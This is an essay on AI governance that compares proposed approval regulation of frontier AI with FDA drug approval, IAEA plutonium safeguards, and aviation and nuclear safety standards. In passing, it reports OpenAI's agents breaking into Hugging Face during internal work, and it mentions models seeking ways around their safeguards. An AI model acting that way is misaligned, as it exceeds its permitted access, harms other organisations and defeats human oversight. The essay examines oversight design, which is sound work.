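Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this system "approval regulation". A regulator requires a company to test a product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The two powers strengthen each other. A company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator is probably harder to satisfy than its own managers. It also has a reason to behave well over many years, since most of its future profits depend on drugs the regulator has yet to approve.

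The power to refuse a drug also gives the regulator influence over how companies test. But Carpenter and Ezell describe the FDA's standards as developing alongside advances in pharmacology and experimental methods, with cancer researchers helping to shape the sequence of trials that drugs now go through. An AI regulator would probably need a similar community of outside scientists.

The system works for medicines partly because of conditions that frontier AI meets only in part.

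| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to approve | A particular molecule | A model that people can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Known companies | Sponsors apply to the regulator by name | A few large developers, but many businesses that adapt their models |
| Tests for known harms | Established measures of liver damage, for example | Tests that may miss harms nobody has imagined |
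| Visible testing | Trials registered with regulators and run in hospitals | Tests that a developer can run privately |
| Little danger before approval | A failed drug usually stays on the shelf | A thief could steal an unreleased model, or its agents could attack others |

The first row makes it unclear what an approval would cover. Suppose a regulator approves a model in January, and in March a customer connects it to software that lets it run laboratory equipment. If the customer needs a new approval, the regulator could face thousands of applications a month. If not, the January tests may not apply to the system people are using. A regulator could require a new approval only when a change adds a listed capability, but someone would have to write the list and test for the capabilities on it.

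The last row matters even more after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal work. Approval before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of also requiring approval for large training runs. Regulators might be able to detect these runs because they use so much computing power, but a training method that needed less would make detection harder.

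Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish their tests after it approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that within five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. They also note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The European AI Office, by comparison, has about 140 staff.

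Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for approval regulation of AI could develop as tests improve and governments learn from other rules. This fits the gradual approach of starting with process duties, but it also means the FDA's success is weak evidence for giving an AI agency approval power immediately.

### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Its members wanted to spread the benefits of nuclear technology without helping more countries to build bombs. Its founding statute allowed it to set up safeguards, including inspections, to keep the material and equipment it supplied from any military use. The statute did not specify how much missing material should cause alarm.

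The International Atomic Energy Agency approved its first safeguards system in 1961, for small reactors, and extended the rules over the following years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, required countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Soon afterwards, a model agreement said that safeguards should detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of this material in time. Advisers settled the amounts that inspectors use later in the 1970s. They chose 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, because someone might be able to make a bomb with roughly that much.

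Countries with opposed interests had therefore agreed on a narrow harm about two decades before they had numbers to measure it. Inspectors used the numbers to help decide how often to visit and how closely to check the records. The numbers remain open to dispute. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms, less than a significant quantity, although the agency's figure allows for material lost during manufacture.

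A precise measure also didn't help where inspectors couldn't go. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme despite its safeguards agreement. Their inspections had concentrated on the material Iraq declared. In 1997 the agency approved a new kind of agreement that gave inspectors more information and wider access.

### Applying the histories to AI

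The table sets the four histories side by side.

| Field | Power to inspect or approve | Harm in view at the start | Later precise standard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American aviation | 1926 | Crashes | Probability scale, 1982 | 56 years |
| American nuclear power | 1954 | Release of radiation | Numerical safety objectives, 1986 | 32 years |
| American medicines | 1938 | Poisonous drugs | Rules on adequate studies, 1970 | 32 years |
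| International safeguards | 1957 | Use of civilian material for weapons | Significant quantities, late 1970s | About 20 years |

The gaps would be much shorter if any written rule counted as a standard, since aviation had 45 pages of rules within the first year. The histories are good evidence against waiting for a numerical limit, but they do little to justify starting with no rules at all. They give some support to people who want to name the main harms first, and a short, plain description of those harms was enough in each case.

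#### Accidents that regulators could see

Regulators in these fields learned much from disasters, but people died before the rules improved. A plane crash, for example, leaves wreckage, and investigators can usually find the cause. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay from the time of GPT-4 on the OECD's AI website, quotes the saying that "aviation laws were written in blood" and argues that AI shouldn't follow the same path. If the first serious AI accident killed a million people, the lessons would come far too late.

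AI can also cause harm that nobody traces back to it. Investigators of an epidemic might never learn that a chatbot had helped someone make the pathogen. But some warnings come before a catastrophe. Three Mile Island killed nobody outright but changed American policy, and the attack on Hugging Face has led to a lawsuit and investigations. A body entitled to incident reports could learn from such events without waiting for deaths, provided companies recognised them more quickly than OpenAI did.

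#### Faster technology

Early aviation also changed quickly. *William P MacCracken Jr*, another FAA history, reports nine approved aircraft types by the end of June 1927 and 287 by mid-January 1930. The inspectors kept up because a new biplane could go through much the same checks as the last one, but a new AI model may have abilities that the previous year's tests weren't designed to find.

Mature regulators can be very slow. In 2006 the FAA asked advisers for consistent rules on hidden failures, which crews don't notice when they happen. The advisers reported in 2010, and Europe adopted their recommendations in 2020. The FAA issued its own rule only in August 2024, according to its *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Meanwhile, it handled some new technology by setting special conditions for individual aircraft. An AI oversight body could do the same, but it would need enough expert staff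 to write new conditions for almost every model.

#### Measurement and deliberate harm

Numerical standards in aviation depend on parts with known failure rates, and those in nuclear power depend on similar estimates. AI models don't divide neatly into such parts. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management* compares them with cars, where engineers rate a fault by how much damage it could do, how likely it is to lead to an accident, and how easily the driver could avoid one. Nobody knows the full range of damage a language model could do, or can study one component's contribution separately. Tools for looking inside models have improved since GPT-4, but they don't yet provide anything like a failure rate for a part.

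The gravest AI risks also include deliberate acts, which these numbers leave out. The NRC's trial goals excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because there was no basis for measuring those risks. The FAA likewise excludes sabotage from the external events in its guidance on system failures. Biological attacks and cyberattacks don't happen at random, and a model that looks for ways around its safeguards won't fail at random either, so the one-in-a-billion figure is a poor guide to setting limits on these risks.

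Nuclear safeguards are a closer match because they assume that a country might cheat. But nuclear inspectors can count plutonium and check whether 8 kilograms are missing from a store. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an AI inspector would have to watch who had access to the model and where it was running.

#### Looking only at survivors

Proposals for AI cite famous regulators that have lasted, which can make the path those regulators followed look more reliable than it is. Suppose that 40 industries set up an oversight body before writing detailed standards, and eight of them got good regulation. Another ten wrote the standards first, and four got good regulation. Two-thirds of the successes would have started with the body, but starting with the standards would have worked twice as often. Nobody has made a count like this for real industries, and people would find it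 hard to agree on which ones had succeeded.

The industries that waited for standards might have been easier to regulate. Both orders occurred with steam boilers. Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people, and the board then wrote the rules. Many other states later adopted a code that American mechanical engineers had first published in 1915, so their inspectors could start with a detailed standard. By then engineers had decades of experience with boilers and a long record of explosions to study.
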